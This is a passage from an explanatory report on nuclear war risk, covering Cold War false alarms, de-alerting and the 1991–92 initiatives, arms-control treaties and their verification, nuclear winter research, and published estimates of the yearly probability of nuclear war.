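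In the best-known story about that day, Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to report 250 missiles, then called again to report 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute away from phoning Carter when he learned from a third call that it was a false alarm. The story comes from the memoirs of Robert Gates, a former CIA director, who heard it from Brzezinski. It fits poorly with Brown's account of an alarm that officers doubted within a minute. Gates may have attached the story to the wrong alarm, since the hour and the figure of 2,200 better match the one in June 1980.

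At 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, Strategic Air Command's screens showed two missiles launched from submarines, then more 18 seconds later. Bomber crews ran to their aircraft and started the engines. A faulty 46-cent chip had caused the false alarm. NORAD tested its communication lines by constantly sending messages that reported zero missiles, and the chip was randomly changing some of the zeros to twos.

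Officers concluded within minutes that the data were false, because the sensors showed nothing, the numbers followed no plausible pattern of attack, and different command posts were seeing different numbers. The Pacific command's airborne headquarters still took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no threat. When NORAD ran the system the same way three days later to find the fault, the false messages came back and bomber crews started their engines again.

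NORAD then changed the test message so that it no longer looked like an attack report. Strategic Air Command told its duty officers to compare NORAD's messages with direct sensor data, under most conditions, before sending crews to their bombers. *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's audit agency, GAO, also describes a separate test site that would keep simulations away from the live system. These changes should have prevented the same mistakes from recurring, but GAO testified in 1985 that other kinds of false events had continued (*Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System*).

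The Soviet false alarm came on 26 September 1983, less than a month after Soviet forces shot down the South Korean airliner. Shortly after midnight, the satellite warning system reported one American missile and then four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty near Moscow, judged the report false. "When people start a war they don't start it with only five missiles," he said later, in an article reproduced by the National Security Archive. According to Physics Today, he also distrusted the satellites, and the ground radars showed nothing unusual. He could not relax until about 23 minutes later, when the missiles should have landed.

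Analysts writing on armscontrol.ru think sunlight caused the alarm. Near the autumn equinox, the sun, the American missile fields and a Soviet satellite could line up so that high clouds reflected sunlight toward the satellite. The following year, the Soviet Union apparently began using another satellite, in a different orbit, as a check.

Petrov probably lowered the risk of nuclear war by sparing his superiors a launch decision at a very tense time, though nobody can say by how much. Popular accounts credit him with preventing a war, but he had no authority to launch anything. If he had passed the report on as genuine, his superiors would still have seen only five missiles and nothing on the radars.

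Hart and Goldwater concluded that the June alarms had not brought the United States close to nuclear war. The evidence supports them, because in each case working sensors contradicted the false report, and no president had to make a decision. The political scientist Scott Sagan thought officials were too reassured by this. He argued that a false alarm could have been much more dangerous during a political crisis, or if the Soviet Union had been testing missiles at the same time.

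Precautions can also alarm the other side. After the 1979 false alarm, the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, complained to Carter that such errors were "fraught with a tremendous danger". In 1980 reporters asked whether Soviet officers might see American forces getting ready and respond in kind, starting a chain reaction. A Pentagon official could only say they hoped Soviet safeguards were as good as American ones.

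The best argument for de-alerting is that all these alarms were over in less than half an hour. If the missiles on both sides had needed even an hour to fire, nobody could have launched them before learning that the alarm was false.

### How to make a weapon slower to fire

Governments have used or considered four main methods, which differ mostly in how long they take to undo:

- **Standing bombers down.** Crews unload the weapons and put them in storage, and need hours or days to load them again. Bombers can turn back after take-off, so they were never the greatest danger in a false alarm. But a loaded bomber can catch fire, as one did on alert at Grand Forks, North Dakota, in 1980.
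- **Disabling missiles.** Technicians lock open a switch so that the motor can't ignite, or remove a part that the missile needs. To undo this, they have to visit every silo, which takes many hours or days for a large force.
- **Storing warheads apart from missiles.** Putting them back can take days or weeks. China kept most of its warheads this way for decades.
- **Removing targets.** The missile stays ready to fire, but its computer no longer holds the coordinates of a target in the other country. Crews can restore them in seconds.

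The last method probably gave the least protection, although it led to the most publicised promise. In January 1994 Bill Clinton and Boris Yeltsin agreed that their countries would stop aiming strategic missiles at each other by the end of May. The United States aimed its missiles at the open ocean instead, so a missile launched by accident would at least have missed Russia.

A leader who believed a false alarm could have had the old targets restored within seconds, a small part of the half-hour timeline. The pledge may not have covered an accidental Russian launch either. Blair and two Princeton researchers, Harold Feiveson and Frank von Hippel, wrote in *Scientific American* in 1997 that a Russian missile fired without a target would automatically return to its wartime one. Neither country could check what was in the other's guidance computers. The pledge was a useful sign of better relations,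 but it barely changed the risk of a mistaken launch.

### The initiatives of 1991 and 1992

The largest real reduction in alert began on 27 September 1991, when President George H. W. Bush gave a speech announcing a series of American steps and inviting the Soviet Union to match them. Hardliners had tried and failed to overthrow the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, that August. The Soviet Union was breaking up with thousands of short-range nuclear weapons spread across its republics, and Bush did not want to wait for a treaty.

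The bombers stood down the next day. *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives of 1991-1992* (Koch, 2012) describes B-1 crews at Grand Forks taxiing their aircraft away from the alert area. Crews did the same at all 11 Strategic Air Command bases, and by evening, for the first time in over 30 years, no American bomber was on alert. Bush also took 450 older Minuteman II missiles off alert, which were already due to be retired under the START treaty he and Gorbachev had signed in July.

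Gorbachev replied on 5 October, promising to take 503 long-range missiles off alert and to keep the weapons for heavy bombers in storage. The promise about bombers changed little, since Soviet bombers were not normally loaded in peacetime. Yeltsin confirmed and expanded these promises for Russia in January 1992.

The two governments went further with short-range weapons. Bush ordered all American nuclear artillery shells and warheads for short-range ground missiles to be brought home and destroyed, and took tactical nuclear weapons off surface ships and attack submarines. He kept some aircraft bombs in Europe. Gorbachev made similar promises, which also covered nuclear mines. By May 1992 all the short-range weapons in the other former Soviet republics had been moved to Russia, and in July Bush announced that the American withdrawal was complete. NTI, an American organisation that works to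 reduce nuclear danger, estimates that these initiatives took perhaps 17,000 short-range weapons out of service. It calls this the deepest reduction in nuclear arsenals to date.

This withdrawal probably lowered the risk of war more than the bomber stand-down did. Many separate units held short-range weapons close to the likely front line. In a war, commanders might have had to use them quickly or lose them to an advancing army. In a collapsing state, they would have been the easiest nuclear weapons to steal. Moving them to central storage reduced both dangers, even before anyone dismantled a warhead.

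The two sides could move quickly because they didn't negotiate the details, whereas the first START treaty had taken nine years to negotiate. But their promises were not legally binding and gave neither side a right to inspect the other. American officials later accused Russia of keeping army warheads that it had promised to eliminate. Russia denied this, and there were no inspections to settle the matter.

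The lack of inspections mattered less than it would in a treaty on the size of arsenals. Each government made itself safer by moving its own weapons away from the front and out of thieves' reach, whatever the other did, so it had little to gain by secretly leaving them exposed. But hidden stocks would matter in a war, and a government can end a voluntary promise as quickly as it made one.

### Would a crisis start a race to re-alert?

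Blair, Feiveson and von Hippel wanted to extend the idea to missiles on both sides. They were particularly worried about Russia, whose warning system was decaying. Russia kept few missile submarines at sea in the 1990s, so its leaders might have expected to lose most of their force if they did not launch on warning. The three researchers therefore wanted the United States to go first, disabling missiles in silos and making its submarines less ready to launch, so that Russia's leaders would feel safe enough to follow.

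Critics, including Pentagon officials, replied that taking missiles off alert could make a crisis more dangerous. If two countries with de-alerted missiles came close to war, each would rush to put its missiles back on alert, because whichever finished first could strike while the other's were still unusable. Each would see the other's preparations and might not know whether they were defensive. Crews would also be handling warheads in a hurry, which raises the chance of an accident.

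The strength of this objection depends on how much damage the side with a head start could do. Suppose that each country has 500 disabled single-warhead missiles in separate silos and can restore 50 a day. A country that starts one day early will have 50 ready missiles while its rival has none. Those 50 could destroy at most a tenth of the rival's force, so the head start gives little reason to attack. But if the rival had moved all its warheads to five depots, the same 50 missiles could probably destroy all of them. Storing warheads away from their missiles therefore gives the most time in a false alarm but can create the greatest temptation to attack first in a crisis, unless the warheads are spread among many well-protected places.

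Submarines at sea are the best answer to the objection that countries would race to restore their silo missiles in a crisis. If an attacker can't find the submarines, winning the race doesn't protect it from retaliation. This works well for the United States, but less well for any country with few submarines on patrol. Russia can partly make up for this with missiles on trucks, but only if it disperses them from their bases. Doing so in a crisis could look like preparation for an attack.

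The two sides could also agree to return their forces to alert in small stages, each visible to the other side and too small to give either a useful lead. Each might keep a few protected missiles ready throughout. Such a plan could slow a race to re-alert, but it would need monitoring that still worked in a crisis, and a government expecting war might shut the monitors out. The United States and Russia have never put such a plan to a real test.

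A government could instead keep its missiles ready but decide never to fire them on warning alone. Because the missiles would already be on alert, a crisis would not start a race to put them back on alert. If enough of its weapons could survive an attack, the government could wait for proof of one, such as nuclear explosions on its territory, before firing. Its rivals could not verify the policy, and a president could reverse it with one order, but it would still lower the risk of a mistaken launch while the president kept to it.

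Another weakness of all the physical methods is that leaders are most likely to put their weapons back on alert in a crisis, when they are also most likely to believe a false alarm. If nine-tenths of the yearly risk from false alarms fell in crises, and governments always put their missiles back on alert then, de-alerting would remove at most a tenth of that risk. It would remove more if leaders sometimes left the missiles off alert, or if a crisis arose too fast for them to restore the missiles.

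On balance, de-alerting should make war less likely if both sides have enough weapons that can survive an attack while off alert. If they don't, the critics may be right, and it would be better to protect the weapons first.

### Warheads still on alert in 2026

Between 2,100 and 2,200 warheads were on high alert in January 2026, nearly all of them Russian or American, according to SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026). That was just over half of all warheads deployed with missiles and aircraft. All those on high alert were on ballistic missiles, so the bomber stand-down has apparently lasted more than 34 years without a treaty. But a false alarm could still give either president the same half-hour decision as in 1979.

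Some countries that used to keep their nuclear weapons at lower readiness are now raising that readiness. SIPRI reports that China and India may now occasionally mount a few warheads on missiles in peacetime, and China has loaded hundreds of missiles into new silos. The United States is working on new short-range weapons, and Russia says it has placed nuclear weapons in Belarus. None of these countries has made a binding promise to keep its weapons off alert.

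Lower alert can reduce the yearly risk for as long as nuclear weapons exist only if it lasts through long periods of bad relations. The bomber stand-down has done so, perhaps because submarines and silo missiles left the United States with little need for bombers on the runway. Standing down the silo missiles would be much harder for the United States and Russia. Neither has had a treaty right to inspect the other's silos since New START expired in February 2026, so each would have to accept without inspection that the other's missiles were slower to fire.

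## Did deep cuts make nuclear war less likely or only less destructive?

The number of nuclear warheads in the world peaked at about 70,300 in 1986 (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025, *Status of World Nuclear Forces*) and had fallen 83%, to about 12,187, by January 2026. No other Cold War measure changed the arsenals as much as these cuts. But a leader fooled by a false alarm could start a war with only a few missiles, so cutting an arsenal from 30,000 warheads to 5,000 does little to make false alarms less dangerous. Cuts affect the likelihood of war less directly, and some only limit the damage a war would do.

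About 2,400 of the remaining warheads are retired but not yet dismantled. The armed forces of nine countries hold the other 9,745 and keep about 4,000 of them on missiles or at bomber bases.

### Where the warheads went

Four treaties set limits for Washington and Moscow:

| Treaty | In force | Main limit on each side |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty | 1988–2019 | No ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres |
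| START I | 1994–2009 | 6,000 long-range warheads, under the treaty's own counting rules |
| Strategic Offensive Reductions Treaty | 2003–2011 | 2,200 deployed long-range warheads |
| New START | 2011–2026 | 1,550 deployed long-range warheads on 700 missiles and bombers |

Kristensen and colleagues point out that most of the reduction happened in the 1990s, though officials often credit recent agreements. None of the four treaties required either government to destroy a warhead. Under the INF Treaty the two sides destroyed 2,692 missiles by 1991, but each could remove the nuclear explosive first and keep it. START I and New START limited deployed warheads and the missiles, submarines and bombers that carry them.

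Each government decided for itself what to do with the warheads it no longer needed, including the short-range weapons that Bush and Gorbachev withdrew in 1991. *United States Nuclear Weapons 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) reports that the United States dismantled an average of more than 1,000 warheads a year in the 1990s. In 2023 it dismantled 69. So the treaties removed missiles and launchers, but most of the fall in warheads came from government decisions that no inspector checked.

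### How each side checked the other

Satellite images can show silos and submarines, but not how many warheads a missile carries. The INF Treaty let each country watch the other destroy its missiles and post inspectors outside one of its missile factories for 13 years. New START was the first treaty to provide for directly counting the warheads on a missile, according to *New START on the Brink* (Liang and Kimball, 2026). Inspectors arrived at short notice and could ask for a count. The two governments also exchanged data regularly, showed each other new types of weapon and promised not to interfere with each other's satellites, as NTI's *The End of New START* explains.

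A few random checks can catch large-scale cheating. Suppose one missile in ten secretly carries extra warheads, and inspectors pick ten missiles a year at random. The chance that none of the ten has extra warheads is 0.9^10, or about 35%, so inspectors have a 65% chance of finding a violation in the first year and an 88% chance within two. They could easily miss a single overloaded missile, but a few hidden warheads would give very little advantage against a rival with 1,550.

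The two countries completed 328 inspections. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of COVID-19, Russia refused to resume them in 2022, and it suspended the treaty in February 2023. General Kevin Chilton, who commanded American strategic forces, had told Congress in 2010 that without the treaty "we have no insight into what they're doing". His claim proved too strong, because the United States could still use satellites and other intelligence to rule out a large breach, though not a small one. The State Department concluded with high confidence that Russia had not gone far above the limits, but thought it might have exceeded the warhead limit slightly in 2024.

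### Fewer weapons to drop or steal

Cutting the number of warheads by 83% would not necessarily cut accidents by 83%, because the yearly chance of an accident varies between warheads. Where the weapons are matters more than how many there are. The crashes at Goldsboro, Palomares and Thule all involved bombers flying with nuclear weapons aboard. Ending those flights did more to prevent another such crash than removing any number of warheads from storage.

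Dismantling a warhead also leaves its most dangerous material behind. The United States stores roughly 20,000 plutonium cores from dismantled warheads at one plant in Texas. Making a bomb from a core is much harder than stealing a finished bomb, and one plant is easier to guard than dozens of bases, so the risk of theft almost certainly fell, though nobody can say by how much.

### Why missiles with many warheads are dangerous

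Crisis stability depends less on the total number of warheads than on how many each missile carries. Suppose two countries each have 100 missiles in silos, each missile carries ten warheads, and an attacker needs two warheads to be confident of destroying a silo. Either country could destroy all 100 of the other's missiles by firing 20 of its own and still have 80 left, so each has a strong reason to strike first.

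If each missile carries only one warhead, an attacker would need 200 warheads to destroy the 100 silos, but it has only 100. Firing all of them would destroy about half the enemy's missiles and leave the attacker with none.

The two countries could also get down to 100 warheads each by keeping ten missiles with ten warheads apiece. Either side could then destroy the other's ten silos with two missiles. The same cut in warheads can therefore remove the incentive for a first strike or leave it as strong as before, depending on how many warheads each missile carries.

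START I made Moscow halve its force of 308 heavy missiles, each of which could carry ten warheads. A second treaty, signed in 1993, would have banned land-based missiles with more than one warhead, but it never took effect. The United States later went down to one warhead on each of its silo missiles anyway. Russia kept missiles with several, which New START allowed as long as the total stayed within the limit. (Submarine missiles carry several warheads too, but an attacker can't easily find them.)

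The INF Treaty covered only a small share of the world's warheads, but it probably reduced the chance of war more than much larger cuts did. American Pershing II missiles in West Germany could hit targets in the western Soviet Union in around ten minutes, about a third of the time a missile from the United States would take. Removing them gave Soviet leaders more time to check whether a warning of attack was real.

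### The same risk of war with fewer deaths

The expected number of deaths from nuclear war in a year is the yearly risk of war multiplied by the number of people a war would kill. Suppose the yearly risk is 0.5% and a war would kill 400 million people. Expected deaths are then 2 million a year. If cuts reduce the toll to 100 million without changing the risk, expected deaths fall to 500,000 a year.

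A measure that cut the yearly risk to 0.125% and left the toll at 400 million would also bring expected deaths down to 500,000 a year. But over a century, the chance of at least one war would be about 12% with the lower risk and 39% with the lower toll. Someone who wants to get through the century without a nuclear war would therefore much prefer the measure that lowers the risk, even though expected deaths are the same.

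The answer also depends on what counts as a catastrophe. If any nuclear war counts, making war less destructive doesn't change the yearly risk. If only a war that kills a billion people counts, cuts that made such a toll impossible would reduce the yearly risk to zero, even if war remained just as likely.

Real cuts probably reduce the deaths in a nuclear war by a smaller share than they reduce warheads, because planners with fewer weapons give up the least important targets first. A country with 1,550 warheads can still hit every large city in another country. Senator Lamar Alexander said in 2010 that New START left the United States with enough warheads "to blow any attacker to Kingdom Come".

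### Would burning cities cause a nuclear winter?

A nuclear war might also kill people far from the explosions. In 1983 Richard Turco, the astronomer Carl Sagan and three colleagues argued in the journal *Science* that smoke from burning cities could block enough sunlight to cause a "nuclear winter". Rain washes out soot that stays low, but soot that a fire pushes above the weather absorbs sunlight, warms the air around it and rises further. It can then spread around the world and dim the sun for years. Sagan suggested that the danger began somewhere around 500 to 2,000 warheads, and he wanted both sides to cut their arsenals below that.

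More recent estimates suggest that even fewer weapons could cause a catastrophe. In *Nature Food* in 2022, Lili Xia, Alan Robock and colleagues considered a war in which India and Pakistan used 100 Hiroshima-sized bombs. Assuming it would send 5 million tonnes of soot into the upper atmosphere, they estimated that about 255 million people would be without food two years later. In their largest case, a war between the United States and Russia with 4,400 bigger weapons, more than 5 billion people could die. They assumed that countries would stop trading food, which is pessimistic but not absurd.

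In 2018, Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, had reached a very different result when they modelled the same 100-bomb war, including how the fires would spread. Their fires produced 3.7 million tonnes of soot, not so far from 5 million, but most of it never rose above about 12 kilometres, and none of their simulations produced a nuclear winter. When they placed 5 million tonnes of soot high in the atmosphere, they got much the same cooling as earlier studies. The two groups therefore disagree mainly about how much soot would rise that high.

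Robock and colleagues objected that the Los Alamos team had modelled a thinly built suburb, with much less to burn than a crowded Indian or Pakistani city. The objection is serious, because in 2020 Benjamin Wagman and colleagues at Lawrence Livermore, another weapons laboratory, found that the outcome depended heavily on the amount of fuel per square metre. With little fuel the soot stayed low, but with more it reached the stratosphere and cooled the surface for several years.

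Evidence from real fires leaves it uncertain whether a nuclear war would cause a nuclear winter. The Hiroshima bomb started a firestorm, but the Nagasaki bomb, which was similar in size, did not. In 2017, sunlight warmed smoke from Canadian forest fires and made it rise through the stratosphere. This supports one step in the theory, but the fires produced far less smoke than a nuclear war might.

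The Los Alamos study gives good reason to doubt that 100 small bombs would starve hundreds of millions of people, but it is much less reassuring about a war between the United States and Russia, which it did not model. If the pessimists are right, the cuts since 1986 haven't ruled out the worst case, because roughly 4,000 warheads are deployed today, close to the 4,400 that case needs. Reaching it would take an extreme war, though, in which nearly every weapon survived to be used. Even under New START, the two countries could deploy a total of 3,100 warheads, well above Sagan's range. Today's arsenals are not below any threshold that anyone can safely rely on.

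### How few is too few?

According to the Arms Control Association, President Donald Trump said of nuclear weapons in November 2026, "You only need about ten, if you really want to know the truth." This is an extreme version of minimum deterrence, the old argument that a country is safe if it can always destroy a few of an attacker's cities, and that more weapons add little. Britain and France have deterred attacks with a few hundred warheads each, although their alliance with the United States has also protected them.

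Very small arsenals have problems that large ones don't. If two countries agree on 1,550 warheads each, hardly anything changes if one hides 50 more, but if they agree on 20 each, the one that hides 50 has 70 against 20 and might hope to destroy all 20 before they can be used. A missile defence that can stop 50 warheads is nearly useless against 1,500 but could stop every warhead from a country that has only 50. Britain keeps one missile submarine on patrol, carrying around 40 warheads, so an enemy that learned to track that submarine could threaten Britain's whole force at sea.

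These objections are strong against arsenals of ten or twenty warheads, but much weaker against several hundred spread over submarines and other protected places. They give no reason to regret the cuts from 70,000. But the next deep cut would have to involve more countries, because if the United States and Russia each went down to 300 warheads while China kept its current arsenal, China would have more than the two combined.

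Some members of the US Congress and their staff argue for more weapons instead. They think US threats to use small nuclear weapons in a regional war are believable only if the United States is also ahead in large ones, because an enemy would then be afraid to escalate. The Pentagon seems to be moving away from this view. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. to Embrace Limited Nuclear War in New Guidance* (2026), a strategy review may put less weight on destroying an enemy's nuclear forces, a goal that has long driven the demand for warheads. The review would also give presidents more options for limited nuclear strikes. The United States could then have less reason to build a larger arsenal and be more willing to use the one it has, which would make a nuclear war smaller at first but perhaps more likely.

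### What has happened since the limits lapsed

New START expired on 5 February 2026, leaving American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons without a treaty limit for the first time since 1972. President Vladimir Putin had offered in September 2025 to keep to its main limits for another year if the United States did the same. Trump called this a good idea but never formally replied, according to *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (Liang, 2026). On the day the treaty expired, Trump instead called for a "new, improved, and modernized Treaty".

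Six days later the Russian foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, said that Russia would stay within the old limits as long as the United States did. Negotiators had reportedly discussed an informal six-month arrangement in Abu Dhabi. But when asked about it on 17 February, the American official Christopher Yeaw said, "I know of no such agreement," according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor* (2026).

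How fast a government can reverse a cut depends on how it made it. Missiles that inspectors saw destroyed take years to replace, while warheads in storage can go back on existing missiles. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* estimates what each side could do:

- The United States could load up to 800 weapons onto bombers, starting within days or weeks. It could realistically add 400 to 500 warheads to its submarines over many months, and up to 400 to its silo missiles over several years.
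- Russia could add about 400 warheads to its land-based missiles and 200 to 300 to its submarines, and load hundreds of weapons onto bombers.

Both deployed forces could nearly double, though the Federation thinks a full build-up is highly unlikely. Some of these steps would also undo the cuts' effect on the likelihood of war. Bombers loaded with nuclear weapons are more exposed to accidents and terrorists, and a silo missile with three warheads is a more tempting target than a missile with one.

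There is little public evidence that either side has started. On 10 February, Semafor's *US weighs expanding its nuclear weapons arsenal* (2026) reported that the US Navy had begun putting more missiles on some submarines. That report was probably premature, because the Navy had sealed four launch tubes on each missile submarine to comply with New START, and Congress had provided money to reopen them only from March. The Federation expected the work to take months at least. RAND's *New START's Expiration Will Make the World Less Safe* (2026) gives a good reason to doubt that a rapid arms race will follow: both governments seem confident that enough of their weapons would survive a first strike. RAND still expects more misjudgements now that the two sides know less about each other's forces.

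The reversal of the INF Treaty's gains is further along. According to SIPRI, Russia is building a base in Belarus for the Oreshnik, the nuclear-capable intermediate-range missile it fired at Dnipro. European governments may again have only minutes to judge an attack.

China has about 620 warheads, up from around 600 a year earlier, and the US Defense Department expects it to have 1,000 by 2030, which would still be only about a quarter of either the American or the Russian stockpile. France has also ordered an increase, and Britain has raised its warhead ceiling. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) estimates that the number of usable warheads worldwide rose by roughly 130 during 2025. The overall total is still falling only because the United States and Russia are dismantling warheads they retired long ago.

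In late September 2026 the Kremlin spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said that talks on a replacement for New START should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*). The Shenzhen summit in November produced no plans for talks on limits, and The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that the leaders set no date for their promised dialogue on nuclear risks. Trump said the Chinese had asked whether he would give up 2,000 weapons in return for a halt to their build-up, which he called "a hard thing" for him to do. President Xi Jinping's published statement omitted China's usual condition that the United States and Russia make deep cuts before it will negotiate. The omission may be a small opening, but China had repeated that condition as recently as February.

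## How far did the yearly risk of nuclear war fall, and why?

Each Cold War measure plausibly made nuclear war less likely, but it is harder to tell how far the total yearly risk fell, because no two nuclear-armed countries have ever fought a nuclear war. Researchers have to estimate the risk from the years that passed without one, incidents that might have led to one, or expert judgement. Their central estimates range from about 0.05% to more than 1% a year, partly because they aren't all estimating the same thing.

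### What 77 years without a nuclear war can prove

The Soviet Union tested its first nuclear weapon in 1949. By 2026, rival powers had therefore had 77 years in which they could have fought a nuclear war. If the yearly risk was constant, the chance of getting through all 77 years was:

| Constant yearly risk | Chance of 77 years without a nuclear war |
| --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 93% |
| 1% | 46% |
| 3% | 10% |
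| 5% | 2% |
| 10% | 0.03% |

The record is very strong evidence against a constant yearly risk of 10% and fairly strong evidence against 5%. But it barely distinguishes 1% from 0.1%, because survival was quite likely under either. Someone who first thought those two figures equally plausible should now favour the lower one by only two to one.

The absence of nuclear war also doesn't show whether the yearly risk fell, because a tenfold rise would fit the record about as well as a tenfold fall. Suppose the risk was 2% a year for the first 42 years, up to the end of the Cold War, and 0.2% for the next 35. The chance of no nuclear war over the whole period would then be about 40%. If the risk had instead started at 0.2% and risen to 2%, the chance would be about 45%.

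The historical record is also biased because only survivors can look back. If every nuclear war killed everyone, all historians would find a past without nuclear war, however dangerous that past had been. This bias matters most for the largest wars. One bomb on one city, or even a war that killed tens of millions, would have left plenty of people to record it, so the absence of smaller nuclear wars is evidence that they are uncommon.

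### Hellman's estimate from near misses

Martin Hellman, a Stanford engineer best known for cryptography, tries to learn more from the record by looking at how close each year came to disaster. In *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, he compares a year to a coin toss. A coin that teeters on its edge before landing safely is more worrying than one that falls flat at once. His example is the supersonic airliner Concorde, which had no fatal crashes before July 2000. Its tyres had failed ten to a hundred times as often as those on ordinary airliners, and more than a tenth of those failures had pierced a fuel tank. In the fatal crash, a burst tyre ruptured a tank and the fuel caught fire. An engineer who had studied the earlier failures could have seen the danger before the crash.

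Hellman applied this method to nuclear war in 2008 and explains the arithmetic in *Optional Reading on Risk Analysis and The Cuban Missile Crisis* (2012). He looked only at wars that might grow out of a crisis over Cuba, and multiplied three numbers:

- **6% a year for a triggering event.** He counted three in 50 years: the American missiles placed in Turkey from 1961, President Reagan's threat in the 1980s to blockade Cuba again, and the American plan for missile defences in Eastern Europe.
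- **One in three for a triggering event becoming a major crisis.** Only the first of the three did.
- **10–50% for a major crisis leading to the use of a nuclear weapon.**

The product is 0.2–1% a year. Full-scale war is less likely because it would need a further step of escalation. *Reflections on the Risk Analysis of Nuclear War* (Baum, 2018) gives Hellman's range for it as 0.02–0.5% a year.

The result depends heavily on the third number, which is based on estimates by people involved in the 1962 crisis. Kennedy put the odds of war between one in three and even. His national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, put them at about one in a hundred, which would make the yearly risk only 0.02%. Another adviser, Douglas Dillon, saw no real risk of a nuclear exchange. Hellman discounted Bundy's and Dillon's views because neither man had known that Soviet submarines near Cuba carried nuclear torpedoes,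 or that Soviet troops on the island had battlefield nuclear weapons. That is a good reason to think Bundy's figure is too low, but it doesn't show what the right figure is.

The other two numbers are also uncertain. Together they amount to one Cuban crisis in 50 years, but a single event in that time is statistically compatible with a true rate anywhere from one every 2,000 years or so to one every nine years. Hellman calls his range a lower bound because it leaves out every other way a war could start. It does omit them, but if he overestimated the danger from Cuba, the total risk could still be lower than he thinks.

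Hellman (2020), in *Comments on NRC Study Mandated by Section 1674 of the FY2020 NDAA*, prefers a simpler argument, which puts the risk at roughly 1% a year, or 0.3–3%. A risk of 10% a year is almost certainly too high, since the chance of surviving 60 years of it would be less than one in 500. A risk of 0.1% seems too low to him, because it would mean that governments could carry on as they are for about 1,000 years before a full-scale war. The argument against 10% is sound, but the argument against 0.1% rests on an intuition, which Hellman says is shared by most of the roughly 1,000 people he has asked.

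A long-run average is also a poor guide to the risk in an ordinary year. Hellman thinks the worst month of 1962 probably carried more than a tenth of all the risk since 1955. A risk of 1% a year for 66 years adds up to 66 percentage points, and if Kennedy's odds were right, that month alone accounted for between half and three-quarters of the total. The risk in most other years would then have been well under 1%.

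### A model of war by false alarm

*Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) estimates the risk from a single pathway, in which a false alarm leads the United States or Russia to retaliate for an attack that never happened. It uses a fault tree, a diagram engineers use to trace how small failures combine into a large one. For this pathway to end in a launch, generally a false alarm must occur, officers must report it to the country's leader as serious, and the leader must decide to fire. The paper multiplies the yearly number of false alarms by the probabilities of the last two steps.

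Barrett and colleagues based their figures for alarms on American records from 1977 to 1983. Each year, officers held between 43 and 255 first-stage conferences about possible missile attacks and either zero or two second-stage conferences. The researchers assumed that the yearly chance of a crisis like that of 1962 was between zero and 6%, most likely 2%. They then used a computer to calculate the yearly risk 10,000 times, drawing a new value for each uncertain number each time.

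The median result was 0.9% a year, and 90% of the results fell between 0.02% and 7%. The median dropped to 0.3% under the assumption that leaders would believe a false alarm only during a crisis.

The most important missing number was the chance that a leader would launch. Barrett and colleagues knew of only one false alarm, the Norwegian rocket of 1995, that had led a leader to consider launching. For events that have never happened, they used a formula that assumes at the start that every probability from 0 to 100% is equally plausible. With one such alarm and no launch, the formula gives an average chance of one in three that the next such alarm would lead to a launch. That figure reflects a lack of data more than any knowledge of presidents. They accept that some of their inputs are probably too high. They also left out many ways the system could fail, and advise readers to trust the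 ranges and trends more than any single figure.

An older calculation from the same records gives a much lower estimate. According to Baum, a 1985 study by Marsh assumed that the United States would launch only if satellites and radars both gave false alarms within the same 27 minutes. That would happen by coincidence about once in 20,000 years, a yearly risk of 0.005%. But satellites and radars may not always have had to agree. Barrett and colleagues quote Bruce Blair's account that the warning command, NORAD, gave equal weight to satellites, radars and intelligence about Soviet intentions, and that any two of them were enough for high confidence in an attack. In a crisis, the intelligence might already point to an attack, so a false alarm from just one type of sensor could be enough.

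The model is more useful for comparing measures. If both countries convincingly kept their missile submarines far from each other's coasts, leaders would have more time to check an alarm, and the median would fall from 0.9% to 0.3%. If only one country did so, it would fall to 0.5%. Secretly taking both countries' forces off alert half the time would also lower it to 0.5%, though this follows almost directly from the assumption that a country won't fire while its forces are off alert. These estimates leave out any new dangers the measures might create, such as a country promising to keep its submarines away and then using them for a surprise attack.

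Nobody outside the US government can say whether false alarms became rarer after 1983, because NORAD has apparently not released the numbers since the mid-1980s. According to RAND, even the government seems to have no consistently used method for assessing the risk of inadvertent nuclear war.

### Sixty incidents

Baum and colleagues took a broader approach and collected 60 incidents in which nuclear weapons were used or might have been, including the Second World War itself. They declined to turn the list into a probability because historians disagree about how close the incidents came to nuclear war. A team led by Patricia Lewis argued in 2014 that many came quite close, while Bruno Tertrais argued in 2017 that none since 1945 had. Accounts of a single incident can also conflict. In some accounts of 1962, a Soviet submarine captain ordered his crew to ready a nuclear torpedo and a fellow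 officer stopped him, while in others the submarine never came close to firing.

The disagreement greatly changes the estimated risk. If each of the 59 incidents after the Second World War had carried a 1% chance of nuclear war, the chance of at least one war would have been about 45%. At 0.1% each, it would have been about 6%. Counting incidents by decade wouldn't show whether the risk fell, because governments keep recent incidents secret for longer.

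### What forecasters expect

*Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, Forecasting Research Institute, 2024) reports the largest survey of experts. In it, 110 specialists in nuclear policy and 41 "superforecasters", people with an excellent record in forecasting contests, estimated the probability that nuclear weapons will kill more than 10 million people before 2045. The specialists' median estimate was 5% and the superforecasters' was 1%. Spread evenly over the period, that is roughly 0.25% and 0.05% a year.

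The specialists' answers varied widely, with the middle half falling between 1% and 18.5%. Superforecasters have proved accurate mostly on questions that resolve within months, so it isn't clear that their lower estimate is more reliable. Few participants came from Russia, China or either Korea.

Williams and colleagues also asked how much particular policies would reduce the risk, and told participants to ignore what a policy's adoption might reveal about relations between governments. This makes the answers unusually relevant to the Cold War measures:

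| Policy | Median reduction, specialists | Median reduction, superforecasters |
| --- | --- | --- |
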